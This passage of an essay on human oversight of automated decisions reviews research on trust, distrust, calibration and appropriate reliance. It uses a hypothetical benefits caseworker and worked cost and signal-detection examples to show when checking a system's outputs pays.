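Peters and Visser argue that users need some distrust as well as trust. Following the organisational researchers Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, they treat the two as separate dimensions instead of opposite ends of one scale. A person with low trust does not expect the other party to do good, while a person with high distrust expects harm and so is sceptical and watchful. A new caseworker who knows nothing about the system may have little of either. An experienced one may have a lot of both, because she expects most decisions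 to be right but knows that some will be wrong and watches for them.

The distinction matters when an agency tries to prevent over-reliance. If the agency only lowers the caseworker's trust, she will rely on the system less even when the system is right. Peters and Visser want her to avoid relying on it only where that would be a mistake, and for this she needs reasons to doubt particular outputs. They cite a statistical analysis of a common trust questionnaire in which trust and distrust appeared as separate but related factors. But they also report that much of the work treating trust and distrust as two dimensions has repeated common-sense assumptions without testing them.

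*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* defines healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards the way people use an AI system in a particular setting, not only its outputs. In its example, a health insurer raises customers' premiums based on a system's predictions of illness. A customer may reasonably distrust the system even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate risks. In the benefits office, this distrust might lead the caseworker to ask whether software should be refusing benefits at all.

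The paper suggests that meaningful oversight may require healthy distrust, because overseers must at least anticipate failures. That seems too strong if distrust includes unease, because a caseworker who knows that 100 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong can anticipate failure calmly.

The paper also considers objections to its proposal. Unease that people cannot fully justify might delay a useful system, but the paper argues that past discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data make some delay worthwhile. A more basic difficulty is that nobody can distrust everything at once. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis trusts her own experience of the disease, so a caseworker without such experience may have nothing to set against the system's answer. Workplace rules may require even a caseworker with good grounds for doubt to follow the output. The paper accepts that individual distrust may achieve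 little without support from institutions or regulation.

Telling people to be sceptical does not seem to help either. Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, who co-wrote the healthy distrust paper, gave people AI advice on classifying images and deliberately lowered its quality during the experiment. Their research centre, TRR 318, reports in a summary, *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, that calling for scepticism tended to make performance worse. The instruction was general and the task was artificial, so a caseworker who knew where her system tended to fail might do better.

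### When a check is worth its cost

Whatever her attitude, the caseworker has limited time and must decide which outputs to check. Ferrario and colleagues count the cost of control among the practical reasons for trusting a system. They argue that a judgement of trustworthiness should weigh this cost along with the probability and benefit of success and the harm of failure. A simple model combines most of these factors. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss averted by catching it, and *c* the cost of the check.

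A check helps only if the output is wrong and the caseworker catches the error, which happens with probability *p* × *d*. On average, a check therefore saves *p* × *d* × *L*, and it pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose the caseworker catches 60 per cent of the errors in the files she checks, catching an error saves 1,000 euros, and each check costs 20 euros of her time. A check is then worth making if the system's error rate is above 20 / (0.6 × 1,000), or about 3.3 per cent. The system in the benefits office is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so a check saves 60 euros on average, which is more than it costs. If an improved system were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, a check would save 6 euros on average, which is less than it costs.

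Under the model, checking is also worthwhile for some kinds of file and not others. In the 200 files with irregular income records, 40 per cent of the decisions are wrong and a check saves an average of 240 euros. In the other 800, 2.5 per cent are wrong and a check saves an average of 15 euros, which is less than it costs.

The result depends on the office as well as the software. If staff cuts raised the cost of a check to 70 euros, because time spent on one file delayed many others, checking would cost more than it saved even at a 10 per cent error rate. The caseworker would then have a reason to let decisions stand, even though the system had not improved. Ferrario and colleagues call a system "relatively" trustworthy when people have reason to rely on it only because they lack a better option. They compare it to an unknown babysitter hired by a family that is in debt and desperate for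 help. In their view, relative trustworthiness is not a meaningful moral goal, and it is often better to improve the alternatives.

The model leaves out false alarms, in which the caseworker overturns a correct decision. Checking all 1,000 decisions would catch 60 errors and save 60,000 euros, at a cost of 20,000 euros in working time. If each false alarm also costs 1,000 euros, overturning 40 of the 900 correct decisions would cancel the remaining 40,000 euros in savings.

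It also leaves out harms that have no price. A wrongful refusal may violate someone's right to equal treatment, and anyone who sets the loss at 1,000 euros is deciding what that right is worth. An average error rate can also hide unequal treatment, as the COMPAS figures show. If a system is wrong in 1 per cent of all cases but in 10 per cent of cases from a small minority, a caseworker who knows only the average will not check any of them.

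The person who does a check may also not be the one who benefits from it. The caseworker spends time checking, but the applicant bears most of the loss from a wrongful refusal. If an undetected error would cause the caseworker only 100 euros' worth of trouble, and she considers nothing else, her threshold for checking rises to an error rate of 33 per cent, so she will not check a system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

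Even if she counts the full loss, a rational overseer checks less as the system improves, and applicants can end up worse off. At an error rate of 3.4 per cent, she checks every decision, catches about 20 of the 34 errors and misses about 14. At 3.2 per cent, she checks nothing and misses all 32. The office saves 20,000 euros on checks, which is more than the roughly 18,000 that the additional errors cost, but about 18 more people receive the wrong decision. Once she has stopped checking, she may also not notice if retraining brings the error rate back up to 10 per cent. Checking a random sample of decisions could reveal the change, but someone would have to require it, because no single check in the sample appears worth its cost while the system seems to be working well.

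### Building distrust into institutions

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, draws such requirements from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies make trust possible by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers are designed for the possibility that officials will abuse their position, and they give citizens some protection if their trust is mistaken. Laux applies this idea to the people who oversee AI, since they may lack the necessary skills or have incentives to do the job badly. He proposes six principles, shown here with possible applications to the benefits office.

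| Principle | Purpose | Possible rule in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | To show that the oversight works | The agency tests whether caseworkers catch errors in files with known answers |
| Periodical mandates | To stop auditors from depending on repeat business | The outside auditor changes every few years |
| Collective decisions | To guard against one person's motives or mistakes | Three caseworkers decide disputed cases |
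| Limited powers of institutions | To stop one body from controlling all oversight | A second auditor can challenge the first |
| Justiciability and accountability | To let people challenge bad oversight | Applicants can appeal to an outside body |
| Transparency | To let the public judge the oversight | The agency publishes the results of its tests |

Under such rules, oversight depends less on the caseworker's own attitude. The agency could require her to examine a random sample of decisions, no matter how good the system's record is, and have someone else review her work. She could then trust the system on most files without deciding for herself when to stop checking. Laux hopes such arrangements will help the public place its trust well, but does not claim they would remove the risks of AI.

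Laux acknowledges that the principles can conflict. Replacing auditors regularly makes them more independent but gives them less time to gain experience. He also expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence. Group decisions, for example, can cancel out individual errors but can also amplify them. Laux was writing about the proposed AI Act, before its text was final. The proposal required at least two people to confirm the results of certain remote identification systems. He argues that two people are almost always too few for pooling judgements to improve accuracy, and that a third would be needed.

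Testing overseers also requires agreement on what counts as a good result, which is easier to reach about deaths and injuries than about fairness. If agencies compare people's performance with machines', some may conclude that the people should be removed. Laux rejects that conclusion because he wants to improve human control and prevent its worst failures.

Laux's case is theoretical, and institutions that restrain politicians may not work as well on a caseworker with 200 files waiting. Moving the distrust to a higher level also leaves open who checks the auditors. Laux suggests that several equally skilled bodies could check one another, but the public would still have to trust that arrangement. A rule that makes the caseworker open a file also can't guarantee that she thinks about it. She may even take less care if she knows that a colleague will review it after her. Whether or not she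 trusts the system, the agency could find out if she is catching mistakes by testing her with known errors.

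## What makes trust appropriate

If a caseworker can trust a system to some degree and still check it, there should be a right amount of trust. Most researchers who study how people use machines say her trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the system can do.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The idea of appropriate trust entered research on automation in 1987, when Muir proposed a model for calibrating people's trust in computerised decision aids. *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) summarises Muir's ideal as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities and performance, so that people neither misuse the system nor leave it unused. Correct beliefs about a system may not be enough to produce such trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes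 a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about a system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gave the idea of appropriate trust its standard form. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They wanted to explain failures that come from trusting automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

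Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Over-trust is trust that exceeds those capabilities. Lee and See call trust that falls short of them "distrust", though "under-trust" is now the more common term.

Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the welfare office tries out two systems, one right 60 per cent of the time and the other 95 per cent, and the caseworker estimates their accuracy at 75 and 80 per cent. Her resolution is poor, because her estimates differ by only 5 points when the systems differ by 35. If she estimated 40 and 75 per cent, her resolution would be good, because her estimates would differ by the full 35 points, but her calibration would be poor, because both estimates would be 20 points too low.

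Specificity is how closely trust matches differences between the parts of a system and changes in the system over time. A caseworker whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the system more on the kinds of files it handles well. If her trust also has high temporal specificity, it falls when the benefit rules change and the system, trained on the old rules, starts making more mistakes. With low temporal specificity, her trust would reflect only the system's long-run record.

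### Matching belief to fact

Later researchers introduced more terms. In 65 studies published between 2012 and mid-2022, Mehrotra and colleagues found "calibrated trust", "appropriate reliance", "warranted trust" and several others, often with more than one definition each. They propose that trust is appropriate when a person believes a system to be as trustworthy as it actually is. Someone who overestimates its trustworthiness over-trusts it, and someone who underestimates it under-trusts it. Suppose accuracy is all that matters. The system in the benefits office is right 90 per cent of the time, so a caseworker who believes this has appropriate trust. She would over-trust the system if she thought it was right 99 per cent of the time, and under-trust it if she thought it was right 70 per cent of the time.

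Mehrotra and colleagues use "calibrated trust" only for trust that someone has corrected over repeated interactions with a system. A new caseworker who happens to start with the right belief about the system therefore has appropriate trust, but not calibrated trust.

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) find it unclear how a degree of trust could match a characteristic such as accuracy. A feeling of confidence and an accuracy of 90 per cent have no common unit. Defining trust in terms of belief avoids this difficulty, because a belief that the system is right nine times in ten is either true or false.

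But the definition leaves out the parts of trust that go beyond belief. Lee and See place trust between a person's beliefs about a system and her intention to rely on it, so they treat belief as only the basis of trust. On Nguyen's account, too, a caseworker who correctly estimates the system's error rate can still trust it too much if she has stopped questioning individual decisions.

### The lucky believer

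Two caseworkers think the system is right 90 per cent of the time. One has read the results of a test on past applications. The other likes the system's clear screens and prompt answers, and guessed the figure. Their beliefs are equally true, so by the definition above their trust is equally appropriate.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. By this definition, only the first caseworker's trust is warranted. One can check by asking how the trust would change if the system's capability changed. If a vendor quietly replaced the system with one that was right 70 per cent of the time, the next round of tests would lower the first caseworker's trust. The second caseworker would see the same screens, still believe the system was right 90 per cent of the time, and so over-trust it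 by 20 percentage points.

Jacovi and colleagues give a similar example. A company with a large budget may produce both a good interface and an accurate model, so the two often occur together, but the interface does not make the model accurate. They also cite a case in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy. Another experiment they cite found unwarranted trust even among data scientists, so expertise does not fully protect against it.

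Trust can be warranted in two ways, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic and extrinsic. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands how the system actually reasons and finds that this matches her idea of good reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who supports a claim with respectable studies. Even if the system follows a simple set of rules, a user who does not know what good reasoning on the subject looks like cannot have warranted intrinsic trust in it. Extrinsic trust is based on the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. It is only as good as the evaluation behind it. The test cases must resemble those the system will meet, conditions must not have changed much since the test, and the test must measure what the user cares about.

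An overseer's trust needs to be at the correct level as well as caused by the system's performance, and the causal test checks only the cause. A third caseworker might learn the correct answers to her first ten files, find three errors and conclude that the system is right 70 per cent of the time. A better system would probably have given her a better impression, so its performance did cause her belief. But her estimate could still be too low, because even with a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, about 7 caseworkers in 100 would see three or more errors in ten files by chance. Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring warranted trust by how much a person's trust changes when an experimenter makes the system better or worse. Someone who overreacts to every error would score highly on that measure.

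### Trust to do what?

Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust in an AI system is always trust that it will fulfil a contract, meaning any explicit or implicit statement of what the system should do. This extends Hawley's account of trust as reliance on a commitment. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of fulfilling it, so it can be trustworthy for one contract and not another. The benefits system can fulfil a contract to get at least 85 per cent of decisions right overall, but not one to get at least 85 per cent right for every kind of applicant.

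The difference matters because a system's average accuracy can differ from its accuracy on every kind of file it handles. The system is right on only 60 per cent of the 200 files with irregular income records, but on 97.5 per cent of the other 800. A caseworker who applies the 90 per cent figure to every file trusts the system too much on the irregular files and too little on the rest, even though the figure is correct overall. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks functional specificity.

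More specific trust would help her. If she is right 80 per cent of the time on irregular files too, she should follow her own judgement on those and the system's on the rest. She would then get 160 of the 200 right and keep the system's 780 correct decisions on the others, for a total of 940. (She may well find irregular files harder than ordinary ones. If she got fewer than 60 per cent of them right, she would do better to leave them to the system.)

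Jacovi and colleagues consider a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than chance. If an explanation shows that the model is more likely to be right on certain kinds of case, a user has reason to trust it on those. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct outputs from its incorrect ones, rather than trusting its general performance.

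A system's average accuracy may not matter at all to the people it affects. Schlicker and colleagues imagine two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, who both want a system to recognise skin cancer with 90 per cent accuracy. The system is 95 per cent accurate on light skin and 80 per cent accurate on dark skin, so it meets the standard only for the first person. An applicant with irregular income is in the same position as the person with dark skin. She would be wrong to trust the system assessing her because of its published accuracy of 90 per cent, even though that figure is correct.

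There is no obvious point at which to stop dividing the files into groups. Irregular incomes might be easy for the system when they come from seasonal work and hard when they come from self-employment. If the division continues until each group is a single file, the system is either right or wrong about each one. A user could match her trust to that only if she already knew the correct answers, so in practice she has to work with groups she can recognise.

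### Why knowing the error rate is not enough

A caseworker who recognises no groups at all can do harm with a perfectly accurate belief. Suppose she knows that the system is right 90 per cent of the time and reasons that she should therefore reject a tenth of its outputs. She cannot tell which are wrong, so she overrides 100 of the 1,000 at random. On average, 90 of those were right and 10 were wrong. She spoils 90 decisions and corrects 10, and the total falls from 900 to 820. As a proportion, the office gets

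0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of its decisions right. The first product is the share of decisions that she leaves alone and that are right, and the second is the share that she overrides and that were wrong. If she overrides a random share *q* instead of a tenth, accuracy is 0.9 × (1 − *q*) + 0.1 × *q*, or 0.9 − 0.8*q*, so every random override lowers the expected total and her best choice is to make none.

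A caseworker who feels that she ought to reject something now and then, but has no good way of choosing what, may choose almost at random.

She lacks what psychologists call sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Changing her response criterion, the amount of suspicion she needs before overriding, cannot give her that ability. Some researchers include it in the definition of trust. Peters and Visser quote one definition of appropriate trust as the user's ability "to know when to, and when not to, trust" a system's recommendations. Mehrotra and colleagues quote another that defines it as the fraction of tasks in which people followed the model when it was right and did not follow it when it was wrong.

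By that measure, the random overrider scores 0.82 and a colleague who never overrides scores 0.90. The lower score reflects the damage done by random overrides, but in the benefits office the measure is just the accuracy of the final decisions, so the colleague could score 0.90 without opening a file. Schlicker and colleagues would describe this as a measure of trusting behaviour, which follows the judgement of trustworthiness and also depends on other things. The table shows how much the definitions differ.

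| Caseworker | Is her belief about accuracy correct? | Did the system's performance cause it? | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test results and overrides nothing | Yes, 90 per cent | Yes | 900 |
| Read the test results and overrides 100 outputs at random | Yes, 90 per cent | Yes | 820 |
| Liked the screens and overrides nothing | Yes, 90 per cent | No | 900 |
| Saw three errors in ten files and follows her own judgement throughout | No, she believes 70 per cent | Yes | 800 |

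The two caseworkers with the best-supported beliefs differ by 80 decisions, and the caseworker whose belief is correct by luck does as well as the better of them. Her belief would become wrong only if the system changed. An agency that checked whether its staff knew the error rate would learn little about how well they override the system.

### Reading the signs

Schlicker and colleagues use the Trustworthiness Assessment Model to explain how a caseworker could form a better view of the system or of one output. The model adapts psychological theories of how people judge one another. People can't observe a stranger's personality directly, but if he wears bright clothes and talks a great deal, they infer, rightly or wrongly, that he is outgoing. Similarly, a user can't observe how trustworthy a system is, so she infers it from pieces of evidence called cues, such as test results, error messages,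 a company's logo or a colleague's opinion.

Her inference is accurate only if four conditions hold. Here the cue is a test showing that the system often fails on irregular incomes:

1. **Relevance.** The cue must indicate how trustworthy the system really is. The test does, while a well-known logo indicates little.
2. **Availability.** She must be able to get at the cue. She cannot if the vendor keeps the test results to itself.
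3. **Detection.** She must notice it. The results may be behind a link that nobody clicks.
4. **Utilisation.** She must interpret it correctly and give it the right weight. She might read the results and still be swayed more by the three errors she saw in her first week.

The last of these is a common weakness. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which lay people gave more weight to a few of their own experiences than to large-scale tests. People also seem to give more weight to errors they see when they first use a system than to later ones.

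Only the last two conditions concern the caseworker. She might detect and weigh every available cue properly and still be wrong because the cue that mattered was missing. Schlicker and colleagues call her assessment justified but inaccurate, and they warn against accusing such a person of poorly calibrated trust when the remedy is to provide better cues.

The model also allows for a user who believes that a system meets some of her standards and fails others, and is uncertain about the rest. She becomes willing to trust the system once she believes it meets enough of her standards, and people differ in how much is enough. Whether she then relies on it depends on the stakes. The model therefore distinguishes a caseworker who knows that the system handles irregular incomes poorly from one who does not know how it handles them, although both might report the same moderate trust on a questionnaire.

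Many cues come from other people's assessments. A designer tests the system and reports its accuracy, a certification body issues a label based partly on that report, and a manager who sees the label praises the system to staff, including the caseworker. These cues save her from testing the system herself, but each person in the chain can leave out information. If the designer reports only overall accuracy, she may never learn of the system's failures on irregular incomes. Some cues are deceptive, such as the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

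Schlicker and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires an accurate assessment of trustworthiness. The random overrider shows that accurately assessing the whole system is not enough. Schlicker and colleagues recognise that users must also judge single outputs and decide whether a given recommendation is among the 5 per cent that are wrong, according to the manual. To do that, the caseworker needs cues that vary from file to file, such as a warning that two income records conflict. A certificate on the wall is the same for all 1,000 files, so it cannot help the caseworker tell which recommendations are wrong.

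The model is a theoretical proposal, assembled from findings about its parts. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues used it to analyse 51 interviews with 65 people about a "virtual doctor" based on a large language model. Reported trust ranged from none to complete, and many people trusted the system only under certain conditions. Interviewees compared it with different benchmarks, held it to different standards and looked for different cues. This supports the claim that people judge the same system differently, although interviews are better for learning what people consider than for measuring how accurately they judge.

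### Accurate but unfair

A belief about a system's accuracy can be too high or too low because accuracy has a single scale. Other parts of trustworthiness, such as fairness, are harder to place on one. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) describe an imaginary university employee, Unica, who oversees a system that scores applicants for a doctoral programme on their predicted performance. She must reject candidates with low scores unless she finds a problem with the scoring, and the university particularly wants her to look for unfairness. Researchers have devised many formal measures of unfairness for such cases, which Biewer and colleagues think are better seen as complementary than as competing.

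Complementary measures can still conflict. Suppose the 1,000 benefit applicants come equally from two districts, and 300 of the 500 in the first are entitled to the benefit but only 200 of the 500 in the second. A system that made no errors would approve 60 per cent of applicants in the first district and 40 per cent in the second, so it would fail the test of demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups. A system that approved 250 people in each district would pass, but it would have to refuse at least 50 entitled people in the first and approve at least 50 people in the second who were not entitled. At best it would get 900 of the 1,000 decisions right, like the system in the benefits office, but it would then fail a test of equal error rates because all the wrongful refusals would be in the first district.

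Demographic parity looks like a poor standard here, because the example stipulates who is entitled. It is more attractive when the ground truth is disputed, for instance because officials have long recorded one district's claims carelessly. Jacovi and colleagues observe that each measure captures a different aspect of fairness and that no system can satisfy every measure.

Believed trustworthiness can be compared with actual trustworthiness only for a specific contract, such as accuracy or even treatment. A caseworker may overestimate how evenly a system treats two districts and underestimate its accuracy. She then trusts it too much in one respect and too little in the other, and the two mistakes do not cancel out. Listing the contracts separately makes each comparison possible, but combining them into a total would require someone to decide how much accuracy a given gain in fairness is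 worth.

### Who sets the standard

In Schlicker and colleagues' model, a system's actual trustworthiness is the degree to which its characteristics meet the standards of the person judging it. In their example, Alice and Bob both want a system to be fair, but Alice means that it should treat everyone equally, while Bob means that those who contribute more should receive more. They may not notice that they disagree.

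People's abilities also affect their standards. If the caseworker, who is right 80 per cent of the time, asks only whether the system does better than she would, a system that is right 90 per cent of the time passes. The same system fails for a colleague who is right 95 per cent of the time working alone, even though both can describe it correctly.

A person can therefore make a system more trustworthy by expecting less of it. Schlicker and colleagues accept this, and point out that lowering one's standards can be sensible for someone who expected near perfection. Doing so is reasonable when people choose tools for their own purposes. But an overseer judges the system on behalf of others, and if she lowers her standards, the applicants bear the additional errors.

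Other parties have their own standards. An agency may count a system as trustworthy because it cuts costs. A certification body applies the criteria of its jurisdiction, so the same system might pass in the United States and fail in the European Union. People who see a "trustworthy AI" label may then assume that it reflects their own standards and not check further. Schlicker and colleagues want everyone in the chain to state their standards openly, so that others can examine them. An applicant could then see that the agency cares mainly about cost, but she would still have no say in that.

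A contract has the same limitation when the people it affects had no part in writing it. Suppose the agency and the vendor agree that the system must get at least 85 per cent of decisions right. The system meets that standard, and the caseworker, who has read the test results, trusts it to keep doing so. Her belief is correct, and the system's performance caused it. The system still gets 40 per cent of decisions wrong for applicants with irregular incomes, and nothing in the agreement gives her a reason to object.

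## How trust affects the detection of errors

An agency worried about unnoticed errors may try to make its caseworkers trust the system less. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn that people who trust a system too little, or are too confident in their own abilities, override correct outputs. Lowering trust should therefore reduce missed errors but lead caseworkers to override more correct outputs. It is less clear that lower trust would make them better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

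### Attitudes and actions

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system, and reliance by recording what they do with its advice. The two may not match. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people may accept a system's advice despite their reservations about it.

People's trust in an AI system predicts, to some extent, how often they follow it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers to a questionnaire about relying on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. The questionnaire therefore accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour (0.425 squared). An agency could survey its caseworkers' trust and still have little idea which of them override the system most often.

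The agency could know how often each caseworker follows the system without knowing whether she does so at the right times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily measure it. A person may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with her.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

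The traditional way to measure reliance on AI advice is to count how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. But if a caseworker would have approved an applicant anyway, her agreement with the system does not show that she judged its output well. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed measures for studies in which the person first decides alone, then sees the advice and may change her answer. The measures cover only the cases where her first answer differs from the advice.

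- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where she was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which she keeps her right answer.
- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where she was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which she switches to the right answer.

Suppose two caseworkers in the benefits office each decide all 1,000 applications before seeing the system's outputs. Each is right 80 per cent of the time, both on the 900 files that the system gets right and on the 100 that it gets wrong. Each therefore agrees with the system on 740 files (720 right and 20 wrong) and disagrees with it on 260, of which the system gets 180 right and 80 wrong. One caseworker is suspicious of the system and the other trusts it, but both override it only on files where their own first decision differed from its output.

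| | Suspicious caseworker | Trusting caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden, of 80 | 60 | 30 |
| Relative self-reliance | 75 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Right outputs accepted, of 180 | 90 | 162 |
| Relative AI reliance | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Right decisions, of 1,000 | 870 | 912 |

Each caseworker does better than the other on one measure, so the agency cannot choose between them using those two measures alone. Without an overseer, the office would get 900 decisions right. With the trusting caseworker it gets 912 right, and with the suspicious one it gets 870.

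The measures leave out the 20 files on which the caseworker and the system make the same mistake. Those errors may be especially hard to catch, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. The measures also require a first answer from the caseworker, which an office will not have if its caseworkers see the system's output as soon as they open the file. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from people with no stake in the task, and in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices.

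Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also object to the traditional approach, because it leads to a contradiction. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet studies using the traditional approach find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much. Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating two kinds of loss. *Reliance loss* comes from following the system too often or too rarely overall, compared with a rational person who has the same information. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases.

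### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements based on uncertain evidence, makes a similar division. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers, on the view that oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors. A wrong output is the signal the overseer has to detect, and there are four possible results.

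| | The output is wrong | The output is right |
|---|---|---|
| **She overrides it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **She lets it stand** | Miss | Correct rejection (she rightly rejects the idea that there is an error) |

Each file gives the caseworker some evidence of an error, such as two income records that conflict. Wrong outputs produce more of this evidence on average than right ones, but some right outputs look odd and some wrong ones look ordinary. She overrides an output when the evidence exceeds her response criterion. The higher her criterion, the fewer hits and false alarms she gets.

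Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence for wrong outputs and the average for right ones. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, and researchers measure the distance in standard deviations of that curve. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, they can calculate it from two observed rates:

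*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The suspicious caseworker catches 60 of the 100 wrong outputs and overrides 90 of the 900 right ones, so her rates are 0.60 and 0.10. Her sensitivity is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. The trusting caseworker has a hit rate of 0.30 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, so her sensitivity is −0.52 − (−2.05), also about 1.53. The two are equally good at recognising errors and differ only in how much evidence they require before overriding an output. A caseworker who overrides a tenth of the outputs at random has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, so her sensitivity is zero.

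The theory also gives the best criterion for a given sensitivity. Right outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones, so if all mistakes count equally, the caseworker should override only when the evidence is at least nine times as typical of a wrong output as of a right one. With a sensitivity of 1.53, she would catch about 25 errors and spoil about 13 right outputs, for a total of about 913. The trusting caseworker is already close to that maximum. A caseworker would need a sensitivity of about 2.0 to catch 50 errors while spoiling only 20 right outputs, for a total of 930.

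The trusting caseworker makes 48 overrides, while the best criterion would lead to 38. If the files contain no evidence beyond what she already uses, she relies slightly too little on the system by Guo and colleagues' definition, even though she lets 70 of its 100 errors stand.

### What a change in trust can do

A caseworker's trust in the system as a whole is the same whichever file she opens. If she comes to trust it less, she will lower her criterion and override on less evidence, whether the output is right or wrong. On this argument, less trust leads to more hits and more false alarms, more trust leads to fewer of both, and neither change raises her sensitivity, because the files contain the same evidence as before.

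If the argument is correct, anything that makes people readier to trust a system should make them accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong. Experiments with explanations partly test this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This gain may not reflect better judgement, because when most advice is right, people can score higher merely by following more of it. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

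*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used Schemmer and colleagues' measures and found a clearer trade-off. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3 and 32.9 per cent higher when explanations included examples than when they only described features of the case. Relative self-reliance was between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent lower with examples than with no explanation. These intervals are wide and the comparison groups differ, but examples seem to have made participants more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice.

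Research on automated aids suggests the same conclusion. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier work suggested that people need less evidence to make a judgement when the aid supports it, though they adjust by less than they should. All this evidence is indirect because the researchers varied the explanations or the aid, not trust itself.

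A good objection to the argument is that trust also affects how carefully people look. Suppose the suspicious caseworker starts to trust the system and reads only half the files, applying her old criterion to those. She now catches 30 errors and spoils 45 right outputs, so 885 files end up correct. She misses as many errors as the trusting caseworker but raises two and a half times as many false alarms, and her sensitivity over all 1,000 files falls to about 1.12. Trust has lowered her sensitivity without changing her criterion.

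An agency that counted only missed errors could not tell these two caseworkers apart. Psychologists face the same difficulty when people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them over time. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (2023) lists three explanations for the decline: a shift in response bias (also called the criterion), a loss of sensitivity, and lapses of attention. Its two online experiments, with 102 and 192 participants, found changes in bias and in lapses. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* adds that a shift in response bias can look like a loss of sensitivity.

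Distrust might raise sensitivity if it makes people read more. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the system. They may have turned to the evidence because they doubted the system, or come to doubt it because of what they read. But a caseworker who already reads the whole file gains nothing from being more suspicious. The claim that trust moves only the criterion therefore applies to an overseer who looks at the same evidence with the same care regardless of trust.

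To raise her sensitivity beyond that, an agency has to change what she can see or how she interprets it. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, include poorly designed interfaces, too little time and gaps in training among the things that stop overseers from noticing relevant cues. Raees and Papangelis report good results from giving people a second opinion and from "cognitive forcing", which makes them think about a case before accepting advice. They list no effect for several common kinds of explanation or for displays of the AI's uncertainty. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) likewise observe that people often cannot tell right advice from wrong, and that explanations have rarely helped as much as researchers expected.

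### How bad is a missed error?

The trusting caseworker's lead of 912 to 870 depends on counting every wrong decision as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed error is *k* times as bad as a spoiled right output. The suspicious caseworker misses 40 errors and spoils 90 right outputs, so she leaves a harm of 40*k* + 90. The trusting caseworker leaves 70*k* + 18. The suspicious one does better if

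40*k* + 90 < 70*k* + 18, or equivalently *k* > 72 / 30 = 2.4.

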